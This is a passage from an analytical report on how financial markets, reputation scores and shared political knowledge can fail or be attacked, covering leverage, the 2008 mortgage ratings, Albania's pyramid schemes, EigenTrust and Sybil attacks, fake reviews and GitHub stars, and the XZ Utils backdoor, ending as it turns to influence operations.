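The damage from a fall in prices depends on leverage, the ratio of an investor's assets to her own money. The table shows how a 10 percent fall in prices affects two investors who each start with $1 million of their own.

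| | 5 times leverage | 20 times leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the fall | $5 million | $20 million |
| Debt | $4 million | $19 million |
| Assets after the fall | $4.5 million | $18 million |
| Investor's own money left | $0.5 million | None; lenders are $1 million short |

A fall of only 5 percent would have ruined the second investor. The first survives, but she now holds nine dollars of assets for each dollar of her own. To get back to five dollars, she must sell $2 million of assets. If many investors do this at once, prices fall again.

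### Why nobody checks, and then everyone does

Lenders could prevent some of this by examining what they lend against, but often it isn't worth the trouble. A pawnbroker who lends $100 on a watch worth between $300 and $500 doesn't need to know its exact value. *Pawn Shops, Information Insensitivity, and Debt-on-Debt*, on niepelt.ch, quotes the economist Bengt Holmström comparing pawnbroking with the modern repo market, where financial firms borrow for short periods against bonds.

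*Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2020) offers a theory of why credit markets stay calm for so long and then fail suddenly. In this theory, debt is information-insensitive when investigating it would cost more than anyone could gain by doing so. People can then trade the debt easily because neither side fears that the other knows something they don't. In the model, lenders also like to take other debt as collateral because its value responds less to news than the value of a share in a business does.

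An example with invented numbers shows when a lender stops accepting a bond on trust. The bond will turn out to be worth either $100 or $60. She is willing to lend $80 against it, and could spend 50 cents on research to find out which it is. If the chance that it is worth $60 is 1 percent, not checking costs her 20 cents on average (1 percent of the $20 shortfall), so she doesn't check. Once that chance passes 2.5 percent, her average loss exceeds the 50 cents that research costs, so she checks.

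If bad news raises the chance to 10 percent, the bond's average value drops only from $99.60 to $96, but a lender who doesn't check now loses $2 on average. The borrower, who hasn't checked either, worries about dealing with someone who has. He can avoid this by asking for a smaller loan. At $65, the lender's average loss without checking falls to 50 cents, and she no longer has a reason to investigate. The collateral has lost less than 4 percent of its value, but the loan has shrunk by almost a fifth. A firm that finances thousands of bonds this way must raise the difference immediately or start selling.

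An attacker therefore wouldn't have to prove that the debt was bad. Raising lenders' doubts from 2 percent to 3 could be enough, while raising them from 0.1 percent to 1 would achieve nothing because they would still be below the threshold. *Collateral Crises* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2012) suggests how lenders get close to the threshold. In its model, lenders' information about each other's collateral goes out of date during a boom because nobody pays to renew it, and eventually a small shock makes everyone want to check the collateral.

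Openness is not a simple cure. Dang and colleagues argue that publishing imperfect information can itself prompt the private investigations that stop trade. But Holmström, in slides on the Bank for International Settlements website, accepts that relying on debt nobody examines also hides risk and makes a crisis more costly when it comes. Gorton and Ordoñez conclude that lenders left to themselves gather too little information, but that removing all fragility would sometimes cost more than it saved.

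### The mortgage ratings

Before 2008, investors relied on letter grades when they bought American mortgage securities. Conversable Economist (2015) repeats Holmström's question of how Wall Street could trade things it knew so little about without anyone asking questions. Part of the answer is that buyers took a AAA rating from an agency such as Moody's to mean that someone had already checked the security. They also expected the next buyer to accept a security with that rating, so the rating was useful even to buyers who doubted it.

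The ratings depended on an assumption about whether borrowers would default together. In a simplified example, a security loses money only if five mortgages all default, and each has a one in ten chance of defaulting. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of a loss is one in 100,000. If the mortgages would only default together, because of a national fall in house prices, the chance is one in ten. Each mortgage is equally risky in both cases, so inspecting them one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

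Few people thought house prices were likely to fall nationwide. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, Henry Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, recalls learning that this had never happened in the United States. Michele Davis, one of his assistant secretaries, describes another belief, that families would give up almost anything before they stopped paying the mortgage. That stopped being true when lenders no longer asked for a deposit and borrowers had none of their own money in the house.

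In the summer of 2007 Moody's downgraded almost 1,000 securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. In August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could not value their mortgage securities. The official American inquiry into the crisis later found that Moody's had downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

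The ratings gave false assurance on an enormous scale, but no adversary arranged it. The agencies had a reason to be generous because the banks that created the securities paid for the ratings. The agencies also shared the common belief about house prices.

### Albania's pyramid schemes

Albania in 1996 and 1997 is the clearest case of a credit collapse that became a collapse of state authority. *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis, 2000) gives the fullest account. Jarvis worked for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had advised the government and warned it about the schemes, so he isn't a neutral judge of the IMF's role.

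When communism ended in 1991, Albania was the poorest country in Europe and few of its people had experience of financial markets. Three state banks held over 90 percent of deposits, and a payment from one to another could take more than 15 days. Businesses turned to informal lenders, most of which did useful work. Other companies grew alongside these lenders. They paid 4 to 5 percent a month on deposits and invested the money for themselves. The largest, VEFA, owned supermarkets, a cruise ship and a television station. Many people believed that the companies were smuggling goods into Yugoslavia in breach of United Nations sanctions, which gave depositors a plausible explanation for the high returns.

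The United Nations suspended the sanctions in December 1995. A month later the companies raised their rates to 6 percent a month, and then to 8 percent around the time of the May 1996 election. New schemes with no real business competed with them. By November, one called Xhafferi was promising to triple deposits in three months, and another, Sude, was promising to double them in two. To invest, people sold their homes and farmers sold their livestock.

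In November 1996 the schemes owed $1.2 billion, almost half of Albania's annual output. A later tally in the same paper, based on the records of auditors and administrators, puts the debt at 64 percent of output and counts creditors equal in number to about half the population. *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (Jarvis 2000) reports that two thirds of Albanians invested. By either figure, most families must have had money in the schemes or known someone who did.

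Some of these people suspected a fraud but hoped to get out before it failed, and others thought the government would back the companies. The second group had some reason to think so, since several companies had given money to the governing party's election campaign, and in November the prime minister accepted a medal at VEFA's anniversary celebrations. The governor of the central bank had been almost alone in calling for the schemes to be closed since 1995. When the IMF and the World Bank pressed the government to warn the public, newspapers accused the IMF of trying to close the country's most successful firms, and many Albanians saw an accurate warning as an attack.

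Sude stopped paying on 19 November. Deposits to the other schemes dried up, and four companies cut their rates to 5 percent a month, hoping to look sound. In January 1997 Sude and a much larger company, Gjallica, declared bankruptcy. Riots began in Vlore, the southern port where Gjallica was based, and spread. The government froze the bank accounts of two schemes, which held $250 million, but took no action against the biggest companies. VEFA kept advertising on television during the violence.

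By the time the government resigned on 8 March, it had lost control of the south, and most of the army and police had deserted. Crowds looted almost a million weapons from the armouries. They also burned customs posts and tax offices, so the state could not collect revenue. Some 2,000 people died in a country of 3.3 million, which is proportionally equivalent to about 200,000 deaths in the United States today.

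A political settlement and foreign troops restored order. The president appointed an interim government of all parties, led by the opposition, and in April it invited in an Italian-led multinational force. An election at the end of June produced a government with a clear majority, and the president resigned. Neither the old government nor the new one used public money to compensate depositors, which Jarvis considers courageous and essential to the recovery. Foreign accountants began to wind up the schemes in November. Some owners resisted with lawsuits and threats, and the accountants did not control every company until March 1998.

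Albania's economy shrank by 7 percent in 1997 and grew by 8 percent in 1998. Jarvis finds that the schemes themselves had limited economic effects and that most of the lost output came from the disorder. So the lost savings don't fully explain the disorder. Many Albanians already believed that the government had rigged the May election, and then they lost their savings in companies whose owners had appeared with its ministers. A more trusted government might have survived the same losses. Albania shows that a credit collapse can destroy a state's authority within months, but it was a poor country with new institutions and a government that had tied itself to the fraud.

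### What an attacker would have to do

To inflate a bubble, an adversary would have to supply credit or make other people's lending look safer than it was. An adversary might be able to afford this in a small economy, since the Albanian schemes owed less than some states spend on a single warship. In a large economy, money alone would be hopelessly inadequate. Securities connected with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big American mortgage companies, came to $5.4 trillion in 2008. Making lending look safer would cost less, but an entire industry produced the American ratings over many years, and an outsider would have struggled to add much to their effect.

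Bursting a bubble looks easier. An adversary could spread doubt about the debt, or hold a large amount of it and sell at a bad moment. One well-known allegation concerns a plan to sell debt in this way.

Investors assumed that the American government would support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac if they got into trouble, although no law required it. The companies were in trouble in the summer of 2008, when foreigners held $1.7 trillion of the related securities. Paulson told the BBC, in *Russia 'planned Wall Street bear raid'*, that a senior person he would not name had told him about a message from Russia to China proposing that the two countries sell their holdings together. According to a passage from his memoir in UPI's *Paulson ties Russia to Fannie-Freddie plot* (2010), the aim was to force Washington to use its emergency powers to prop up the companies. He says that China declined.

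The evidence is thin. Paulson didn't see the message and is repeating what someone told him about it. HousingWire's *China denies discussing dumping US mortgage bonds* reports that China's foreign ministry denied any such discussion took place, and Reason's *From Russia With Love* reports that Russian officials denied it too. One would expect these denials whether or not the discussion happened. A Chinese official might also have had his own reasons for reminding the Treasury Secretary of the harm China could do and was choosing not to do.

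Steil and Walker report in *The Dangers of Debt* that Russia sold $170 billion of this kind of debt during 2008 and China sold almost $50 billion in the second half of the year. The gap between the debt's yield and the yield on US Treasury bonds widened sharply. American firms that had borrowed against the bonds had to put up more collateral, and in September the US government took control of both companies.

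However, Russia had an ordinary reason to sell: it needed cash. It spent heavily to support the rouble, and its reserves fell by a third, according to a news report that the Council on Foreign Relations reproduced. (That report puts Russia's holdings at the start of 2008 at about $100 billion, well below the sales in Steil and Walker's figures, which may also cover other agencies' bonds.) Central banks in general also sold agency bonds that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The central bank panic of 2008* estimates that they sold close to $100 billion in 2008, after buying $300 billion in 2007.

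The alleged plan also shows how an attacker's own holdings limit what it can do. Suppose a state holds $400 billion of bonds and sells $50 billion, and the price falls by 5 percent as a result. It loses up to $2.5 billion on the sale and another $17.5 billion on the bonds it keeps. China was the largest foreign holder, which probably explains its refusal better than any goodwill towards Washington. Russia's proposal, if there was one, might have avoided this problem, because a rescue would have protected whatever bonds the sellers kept. In that case, the proposal was closer to a creditor putting pressure on a guarantor than to an attempt to wreck the American economy.

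A creditor can apply gentler pressure by declining to buy bonds, which costs it little and is hard to call an attack. The Japan Times (2015) reports that when Paulson asked Chinese officials not to sell American bonds, they replied that they wouldn't sell, but wouldn't buy either until others did.

The foreign central banks' sales of agency bonds did not cause the wider crisis either. Setser (2019), in *Capital Flows into the United States*, attributes the crisis to a loss of confidence in the asset-backed securities that banks held, and points out that China was adding to its reserves at a record pace in the early stages. The central banks moved their money into Treasury bonds, and the Federal Reserve bought agency bonds to fill the gap. A target country that can create the currency it borrows in has a strong defence against this kind of selling.

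Minsky's theory is a more basic problem for the idea of an attack, because it explains booms and crashes without any outside shock. The crashes in Albania and the American mortgage market happened without an attacker. The usual reply is that an attacker only has to make an existing weakness worse, as with the lender whose doubts are already close to 2.5 percent. But a market that close to failure might have failed the next month anyway.

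Timing may also work against the attacker. In the earlier example of a borrower whose funds grow by half in each round, a collapse after ten rounds leaves creditors about $113 short for every dollar he first borrowed, while a collapse after five leaves them only $13 short. Bursting a bubble early can therefore help the target by limiting its losses. An attacker who wants the greatest damage has to wait, without knowing how long the boom will last. In July 2006, Treasury Secretary Paulson, who had run Goldman Sachs, warned President Bush that a financial crisis was overdue but never mentioned mortgages. If he could not tell where the crisis would start, a foreign intelligence service probably couldn't either.

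### Politics after a crash

An attacker might care less about the money than about how voters react to a financial crisis. *Going to extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) covers more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After financial crises, government majorities shrank and politics became more polarised. Far-right parties gained most, increasing their share of the vote by about 30 percent on average, which would take a party from 10 percent of the vote to 13 percent.

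These effects did not follow normal recessions or severe shocks of other kinds, according to a passage from their work that the economist Brad DeLong (2015) quotes in *Must-Read*. Losing a job hurts as much in one slump as in another, so hardship alone can't be the reason. People may be angrier when they can see that bankers took risks and governments rescued them. But financial crises don't happen at random, and countries where politics is already breaking down may be more likely to have them.

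*Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler, Peydró and Voth, 2022) gives stronger evidence of cause and effect by comparing towns within one country. It examines the failure of Danatbank, one of Germany's largest banks, in the banking crisis of 1931. Support for the Nazis rose more in towns where many firms depended on the bank than in towns where few did, and the effect was stronger where there was a history of antisemitism.

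Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda blamed him for the crash. Dresdner Bank's failure in the same crisis also reduced local incomes, but the Nazis gained less from it. This suggests that the explanation people heard for the losses mattered as well as the losses. The Nazis didn't cause Danatbank's failure, but they were ready with someone to blame when it happened, which is much easier than bursting a bubble and doesn't require controlling when it bursts.

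### The debt behind AI investment

The boom in AI investment, still under way in late 2026, has some of the same weaknesses. One is circular financing, in which a supplier gives money to a customer who spends it on the supplier's products. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill data centres with Nvidia's chips. The next month its rival AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to about a tenth of AMD's shares for almost nothing, in stages, as OpenAI installed AMD's chips and AMD's share price rose.

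Such deals can be sensible, and carmakers have lent money to their customers for a century. But these deals make several kinds of evidence depend on each other. The supplier's sales support its share price, and the high share price makes it easier to finance the customer who provides the sales. If demand for AI were lower than expected, the customer would be in difficulty, the supplier would lose orders, and its stake in the customer would lose value, all at the same time.

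Borrowing adds to the risk. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company to build a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, mostly with borrowed money. Meta rents the site and has promised to cover part of any loss in its value if Meta stops renting. Lenders are relying more on Meta's promise than on the building, whose equipment will be out of date within a few years.

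In Minsky's terms, a company that can pay for its data centres from profits is a hedge borrower, even if it spends enormous sums. A company that needs new investors each year to pay for computing it has already ordered is closer to Ponzi finance, a term that does not imply fraud here. The AI industry contains both kinds of company, and deals between them tie them together.

The companies announced the largest of these arrangements publicly and want them to succeed, and there is no sign that anyone designed them to fail. The private loans are the weakness an attacker could exploit, because outsiders mostly can't see their terms. A false report that one large borrower had missed a payment would be hard to disprove quickly, and lenders who had never examined their collateral might all decide to examine it at the same time.

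## Reputation scores and how they are corrupted

Trust metrics are scores computed from ratings, links or past conduct and used to decide whom or what to rely on. Letter grades let investors buy American mortgage securities they had never examined, and shoppers use star ratings in much the same way.

### From an average to EigenTrust

The simplest trust metric is an average. Suppose a householder calls only plumbers rated above 4 stars. She won't call a plumber whose 20 honest reviews average 3.5. If he buys 20 five-star reviews, his average rises to 4.25 and she calls him. An average gives every review the same weight, so he only has to pay for 20 reviews to change his reputation.

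A score that adds up ratings has a different fault, because enough good ratings can hide many bad ones. The auction site eBay once scored sellers by subtracting bad ratings from good ones over six months, so a seller with 100 good ratings and 40 bad ones would score 60 and outrank someone with 50 good ratings and no bad ones.

An obvious improvement is to give more weight to the opinions of people who are themselves trusted. But how trusted they are depends on other people's opinions, which also have to be weighted. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a way to resolve this circularity in file-sharing networks, where strangers copied music and other files from each other's computers and some members supplied fakes.

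Each member keeps a count for every other member, adding one for a good file and subtracting one for a bad file. Negative totals become zero. The member then divides each count by the sum of all of them, so that everyone has exactly one unit of trust to give away. Without this step, a cheat could award his friends a million points each. The scores are the solution to

t = (1 − *a*)C′t + *a*p

Here t lists the members' scores, which add up to 1. C is a table of who trusts whom, with a row for each member who gives trust and a column for each who receives it. C′ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so C′t adds up the trust each member receives, weighted by the givers' own scores. The list p divides one unit of trust among a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the final score comes from p rather than from ratings.

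A member's score can also be understood as the share of time that someone wandering through the network in search of reliable people would spend with that member. At each step she usually follows a recommendation from the member she is visiting, but with probability *a* she returns to a founder and starts again. A computer calculates the scores by starting with p and applying the formula repeatedly until the numbers settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members.

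### Two colluders join a network of four

Suppose Ana founded a small network and is its only pre-trusted member. She divides her trust equally between Ben and Cleo. Ben divides his between Ana and Cleo, Cleo divides hers between Ana and Dan, and Dan trusts only Ana. Let *a* be 0.2.

Ben receives half of Ana's trust, reduced by a fifth, so his score is 0.4 times hers. Cleo gets the same amount from Ana plus 0.4 times Ben's score, for a total of 0.56 times Ana's. Dan gets 0.4 times Cleo's score, or 0.224 times Ana's. The scores must add up to 100 percent, so Ana's is 45.8 percent.

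Then Eve and Finn join. Eve deals honestly with Dan until he divides his trust equally between her and Ana. She and Finn give all their trust to each other and cheat everyone else. The table shows the scores, in percent, before they join and after they join with three values of *a*.

| Member | Before, *a* = 0.2 | After, *a* = 0.2 | After, *a* = 0.5 | After, *a* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45.8 | 38.0 | 59.5 | 0 |
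| Ben | 18.3 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 0 |
| Cleo | 25.6 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 0 |
| Dan | 10.3 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Eve and Finn together | – | 17.0 | 2.3 | 100 |

In the last column nobody is pre-trusted. Dan passes half of his trust to Eve in every round and none of it comes back, so eventually Eve and Finn have all the trust. The wanderer who reaches Eve can never get back to the others. Pre-trusting Ana prevents this because the wanderer repeatedly jumps back to her. A higher *a* makes these jumps more frequent, but it also makes the scores reflect the founder's opinion more and the members' experience less.

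With *a* at 0.2, the colluders still gain a good deal. If Eve had trusted Ana instead of Finn, she would have scored 3.9 percent and Finn nothing. By praising each other, Eve and Finn score 17 percent between them. Eve alone scores 9.5 percent, which puts her above Dan, although her whole score depends on his trust in her.

The method also depends heavily on who chooses p. If the designers had mistakenly pre-trusted Eve instead of Ana, Eve and Finn would again have ended up with everything. Kamvar and colleagues stress that no pre-trusted member may belong to a group of colluders, and suggest choosing very few, but leave how to choose them to later research.

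In simulated networks of about a hundred members, 40 percent of whom colluded, about 87 percent of downloads were fake if people chose sources at random, and about 10 percent if they used the scores. Honest members passed on a bad file by mistake 5 percent of the time, so the colluders achieved very little. They did better when they supplied genuine files in half of their transactions, which raised the share of fakes to 28 percent. They could supply fewer genuine files by dividing the work. Some members supplied only genuine files and used the reputation this earned to recommend the cheats. For 5,000 fake downloads, this team had to provide about 400 genuine ones, while colluders who each mixed good files with bad had to provide more than 1,000.

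### Why false identities are hard to stop

An account in a reputation system doesn't have to belong to a real person. In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many false identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed why such attacks are so hard to prevent when no central authority verifies identities.

Requiring newcomers to solve a puzzle doesn't stop one person from joining a network under many identities. If each puzzle keeps an ordinary laptop busy for an hour, someone with the computing power of 500 laptops can bring in 500 identities at once. And unless every member solves a puzzle at the same time, someone with one laptop can bring in 24 identities a day indefinitely. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers fails too. If three members' approval is enough, an attacker who gets three accounts in can use them to admit any number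 of others.

Douceur concluded that a large network could avoid these problems only under unrealistic conditions, such as all members having nearly equal computing resources and checking each other simultaneously. The alternative is an authority that gives each person exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring this. In practice someone has to check people individually, often face to face, and must also cancel identities that are lost or stolen. (Proof-of-personhood schemes try to establish that each account belongs to a different living person.)

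A better formula for the scores can't fully replace such checks. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist false identities. The computer scientist Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if members' scores stay the same when they exchange names. This seems fair, because only the pattern of ratings counts.

A symmetric reputation function fails because an attacker can create a false twin for every member of the network and make the twins rate each other exactly as the real members do. The network then has two identical halves, and the function must give equal scores to members in matching positions because only their names differ. The twin of the most trusted real member therefore scores as high as the original, even though no real person has ever dealt with the twin.

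To resist this, a system must treat somebody as special, for example by calculating trust from the point of view of the person asking. Suppose Ben would trust Dan with $50, and Dan would trust Eve with $20. If a chain of trust is only as strong as its weakest link, Ben should trust Eve, and anyone he knows only through her, with at most $20. Fifty fake friends vouching for Eve would not raise her score. The drawbacks are that Eve no longer has a single public score and that Ben learns nothing about people he has no chain to.

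All users can instead start from the same trusted few, as in EigenTrust, but this asymmetry alone does not prevent the attack. EigenTrust treats Ana differently from everyone else, and Eve still gained from Finn. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trick against a closely related method, using one attacker and one false identity with two strong links between them.

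They also raise a problem with the usual definition of success, which requires only that no false account ever score higher than its owner. A hundred accounts with modest scores can be worth more than one with a high score. If Eve has a hundred false friends and each can borrow $20 through Dan's recommendation, together they can borrow $2,000, unless the system tracks how much has already been lent on his word. Stannat and colleagues propose a stricter test, which adds up the benefits from all of an attacker's accounts. A system passes only if the attacker can't get unlimited benefits from a limited contribution.

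A cheat can also abandon a bad reputation when new identities are easy to create. EigenTrust gives newcomers a score of zero and turns negative counts into zero, so a known cheat can have the same score as a newcomer. Nobody would choose a member with a score of zero, so Kamvar and colleagues reserved 10 percent of downloads for such members. An attacker can fill that group with thousands of identities and use each one only once. This hurts honest newcomers most. Ten of them among a thousand false ones would get about one percent of the reserved downloads and have little chance to prove themselves. Charging for new identities makes the attack more expensive, but it also raises the cost of joining for everyone.

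### An honest record built for one betrayal

Some attackers don't need false ratings. Kamvar and colleagues describe a member who sends a virus once in every hundred requests and a genuine file the other 99 times. They admit that EigenTrust doesn't address this case. It may even favour the attacker, whose net count after a hundred transactions is 98, while an honest member who makes mistakes 5 percent of the time scores 90.

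The 2024 attack on XZ Utils worked this way but took much longer. XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A volunteer named Lasse Collin had maintained it for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful improvements. The following spring, accounts with almost no other history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand over some of the work. Collin replied that he had been having mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By early 2023, Jia Tan could approve changes and publish new versions.

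In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of XZ Utils with a back door that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many computers that accept remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. The altered versions had reached test editions of several Linux systems, but not the editions that most servers ran.

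Jia Tan's earlier contributions were real work, so a score based on past conduct would have rightly rated the contributor highly until the final weeks. The accounts that pressed Collin were probably false identities, but their pressure had an effect because he was tired and working alone. Nothing in the contributor's record revealed the attack. Freund found it by investigating a half-second delay in the software, which he could easily have ignored.

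Nobody has publicly shown who was behind the name or what they meant to do with the back door. Two years of patient work suggests that an organisation was paying someone to do it, though a determined individual could have done it alone. The attacker wanted access to computers, and any damage to trust among volunteer programmers was a side effect, as it was in the Saudi Aramco and Sony attacks.

### Bought reviews and bought stars

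Purchased ratings are much more common than long betrayals. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked products whose Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews. After they stopped, average ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, especially for new products. This suggests that most of the sellers were promoting poor products, because real customers would have kept praising good products that had used fake reviews to get noticed.

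Rivals can also use fake reviews against each other. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, in *Promotional Reviews* (2014), compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only people who had booked could. Hotels with a small independent competitor next door had relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor. This is indirect evidence of fake reviews, but it is what one would expect if the cost of a false identity matters, because a hotelier would have had to book a room to attack a neighbour on Expedia.

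The largest measurement concerns GitHub, a website where programmers publish and share software code. Users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Programmers use star counts to choose software, and some investors use them to choose companies. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the site's public records from July 2019 to December 2024, which contained 326 million stars.

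"Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub" reports a search for two patterns in the stars that accounts give to software projects. One was an account that gave a single star and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within the same 30 days, as they would if a merchant selling stars were using them to fill orders. The search found 6.0 million suspicious stars. After the removal of projects that fake accounts might have starred only to look normal, 18,617 projects remained that had probably run a fake-star campaign. At the peak, in July 2024, these made up about one in six of the projects that received at least 50 stars that month.

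Most of these projects were traps, often named to attract people looking for pirated software, game cheats or programs for trading cryptocurrency. By January 2025, about 90 percent had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 percent of ordinary projects. One that stayed online long enough to be examined had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect, and contained code to steal cryptocurrency. The rest included many AI and blockchain projects, whose owners may have wanted to impress customers or investors.

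Fake stars were poor value for the project owners who bought them. A 1 percent increase in a project's fake stars was associated with a 0.07 percent increase in real ones the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After two months the effect turned slightly negative. The fake stars may not have caused these changes, warn He and colleagues, since an owner who buys stars may be bad at running a project in other ways.

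The method can't prove that any particular star is fake. It found 81 percent of the projects in one known malware campaign, but that campaign was crude. A patient attacker who used established accounts and spread the stars over a year would probably escape both tests, so the figures are most reliable for the cheaper fake stars.

AI could make the more expensive ways of manipulating reputation scores cheaper. *Forging Social Proof*, a 2020 post on the blog The Longest Now, predicted that software would fake agreement in millions of small online groups, but it offered no measurements. A program can now write a convincing review for almost nothing, and the larger expense is probably obtaining an account with a believable history.

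### Why honest sellers leave

A corrupted score misleads the people who rely on it and takes income from honest sellers. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes how this can destroy a market, using the example of used cars, where buyers can't tell the bad ones ("lemons") from the good ones. Buyers offer a price based on average quality. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, who stop selling, so average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

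Suppose a town has seven honest roofers and three cheats. An honest repair is worth $100 to a customer, and a cheat's repair is worth nothing. The honest roofers' costs are $72, $68, $64, $60, $55, $45 and $30. While the town's ratings are reliable, customers pay an honest roofer up to $100 and avoid the cheats.

Then the ratings no longer distinguish honest roofers from cheats. A customer now has a seven in ten chance of an honest repair, so she will pay at most $70, and the roofer whose costs are $72 leaves the market. With six honest roofers and three cheats, a repair is worth about $67 on average, so the roofer whose costs are $68 leaves too. The price falls to $62.50, which drives out the next, and so on until only the cheats are left.

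With two cheats instead of three, the average repair would be worth about $78, which is more than any honest roofer's costs, so all seven honest roofers would stay. The third cheat destroys the market, and there is little sign of danger before he arrives. An attacker could ruin the trade with a small intervention at the right moment, but would need to know the roofers' costs to time it.

Real markets seldom unravel so completely. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as ways for good sellers to distinguish themselves. A customer who no longer believes star ratings can ask a neighbour, or insist on paying only after the new roof has been tested by heavy rain. These safeguards take more effort than checking a score and favour established firms over newcomers, so a town can be considerably worse off even if some of its roofers stay in business.

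Scores can also lose their meaning without any fraud. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) found that the typical eBay seller had 100 percent positive feedback. Buyers often left no feedback after a bad purchase, perhaps because they disliked arguments or feared a complaint in return. When nearly every seller has a perfect score, buyers learn almost nothing from it, so an attacker can do little to make it less useful.

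### Reputation granted in advance

All these systems at least claim to reward what people have done, but people also give credit for promises. Suppose a builder announces that he will repair a town's school within two years. The local paper praises him, and three months later he uses the praise to win a contract for the library. If he wins another contract every three months, he will have eight before the school repairs are due. His reputation will have grown the whole time, though he won't have finished anything.

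The builder may be sincere, but it is a mistake to treat the announcement as a track record. The town can avoid this by checking the school before hiring him for the library. That means waiting two years, though, and a town that waits may lose a good builder to one that doesn't. Early praise also makes doubts awkward to raise, because they would call into question the public judgement of the newspaper and the council.

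An organization can gain trust it has not earned from people who built their reputations in another field. Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, had the former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on its board. He had earned his reputation in diplomacy, which was no evidence that a machine could test a drop of blood. EigenTrust similarly assumes that members who supply good files also give honest ratings, and the attackers who supplied only genuine files and recommended cheats exploited this assumption.

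An adversary could use promises to build the false trust described earlier in connection with FTX, and would need less money because promises are free. It would also be hard to accuse the adversary before the first deadline, because no promise would have been broken yet.

### Whether one failure spreads

A false reputation on one score may carry over to another. Separately, if the falsehood comes out, people may stop believing other scores too.

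The GitHub study gives fairly reassuring evidence on the first. GitHub publishes a list of trending projects, which depends partly on stars. He and colleagues searched an archive of that list and found only 78 of the 18,617 suspected projects, although the archive covered just five programming languages. Another 229 had links to packages in the public collections from which programmers install software, but no other package relied on about 70 percent of those packages. A security company that added the researchers' detector to its product raised alerts for 283 out of two million customers' software inventories. Fake stars were easy to buy, but they rarely led to wider visibility or use. Exceptions could still matter a lot, because a single widely used package can reach thousands of programs.

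Distrust of one thing seems to spread to others of the same kind. Nosko and Tadelis found that eBay buyers who had a bad experience with one seller were less likely to buy from anyone on the site again. Each dishonest seller therefore harmed all the others, who could not prevent it.

The fraud of Bernard Madoff, an American investment manager whose fund collapsed in December 2008, provides a test outside the internet. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) compared communities that were more and less exposed to his fraud. People in the more exposed communities withdrew money from investment advisers who had nothing to do with him, but put more into banks, even though there was a banking crisis. They had lost confidence in a type of adviser rather than in finance altogether, and moved to something that felt safer.

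A fall in share prices can easily be mistaken for spreading distrust. In January 2002 the auditor Arthur Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. Chaney and Philipich found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell around that time, as if investors no longer trusted any accounts it had approved. In 2008 Nelson, Price and Rountree argued that other news from those days explained much of the fall.

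None of these studies tests whether distrust of a reputation score spreads to something as different as a court or an election. The Madoff result even suggests that people who stop relying on one thing may rely more on another. They can do that only if they have a good alternative, and an attacker who corrupted several scores at once might leave them without one.

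## Persuasion campaigns and the loss of common knowledge

An election depends on the losing side accepting the count, much as a bank depends on its customers leaving their money in. An influence operation, an organised and usually concealed effort to change what a population believes or does, can weaken that acceptance.

Suppose an attacker wants to undermine a town's vote on a new bypass. He might change a belief by persuading people that the road will flood. He might create general doubt by spreading so many contradictory stories about the count that residents give up trying to find out what happened. Or he might invent hundreds of residents who say online that they will ignore the result. A real resident could then misjudge what her neighbours think, even though her own opinions of the road and the count haven't changed.

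Researchers have mostly studied changes in belief, because they can measure them by asking people for their opinions before and after a message. But people can disagree about something like a road bypass and still accept the result, so general doubt and mistakes about other people's views probably matter more for collective trust.

### What citizens need to agree on

Henry Farrell and Bruce Schneier (2018), in *Information Attacks on Democracies*, tried to explain why the same disinformation campaigns seemed to steady Russia and unsettle the United States. Farrell, a political scientist, and Schneier distinguish common political knowledge, which people broadly agree on, from contested political knowledge, which they don't. American voters have usually agreed on how elections work and argued about taxes. "Contested" also covers things people are simply unsure of, such as who will win next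 time. (Common political knowledge is a looser idea than the common knowledge described earlier, since people can agree on something without knowing that everyone else agrees.)

Democracies and autocracies need different things to be common knowledge. The table follows the longer version of the argument, *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018).

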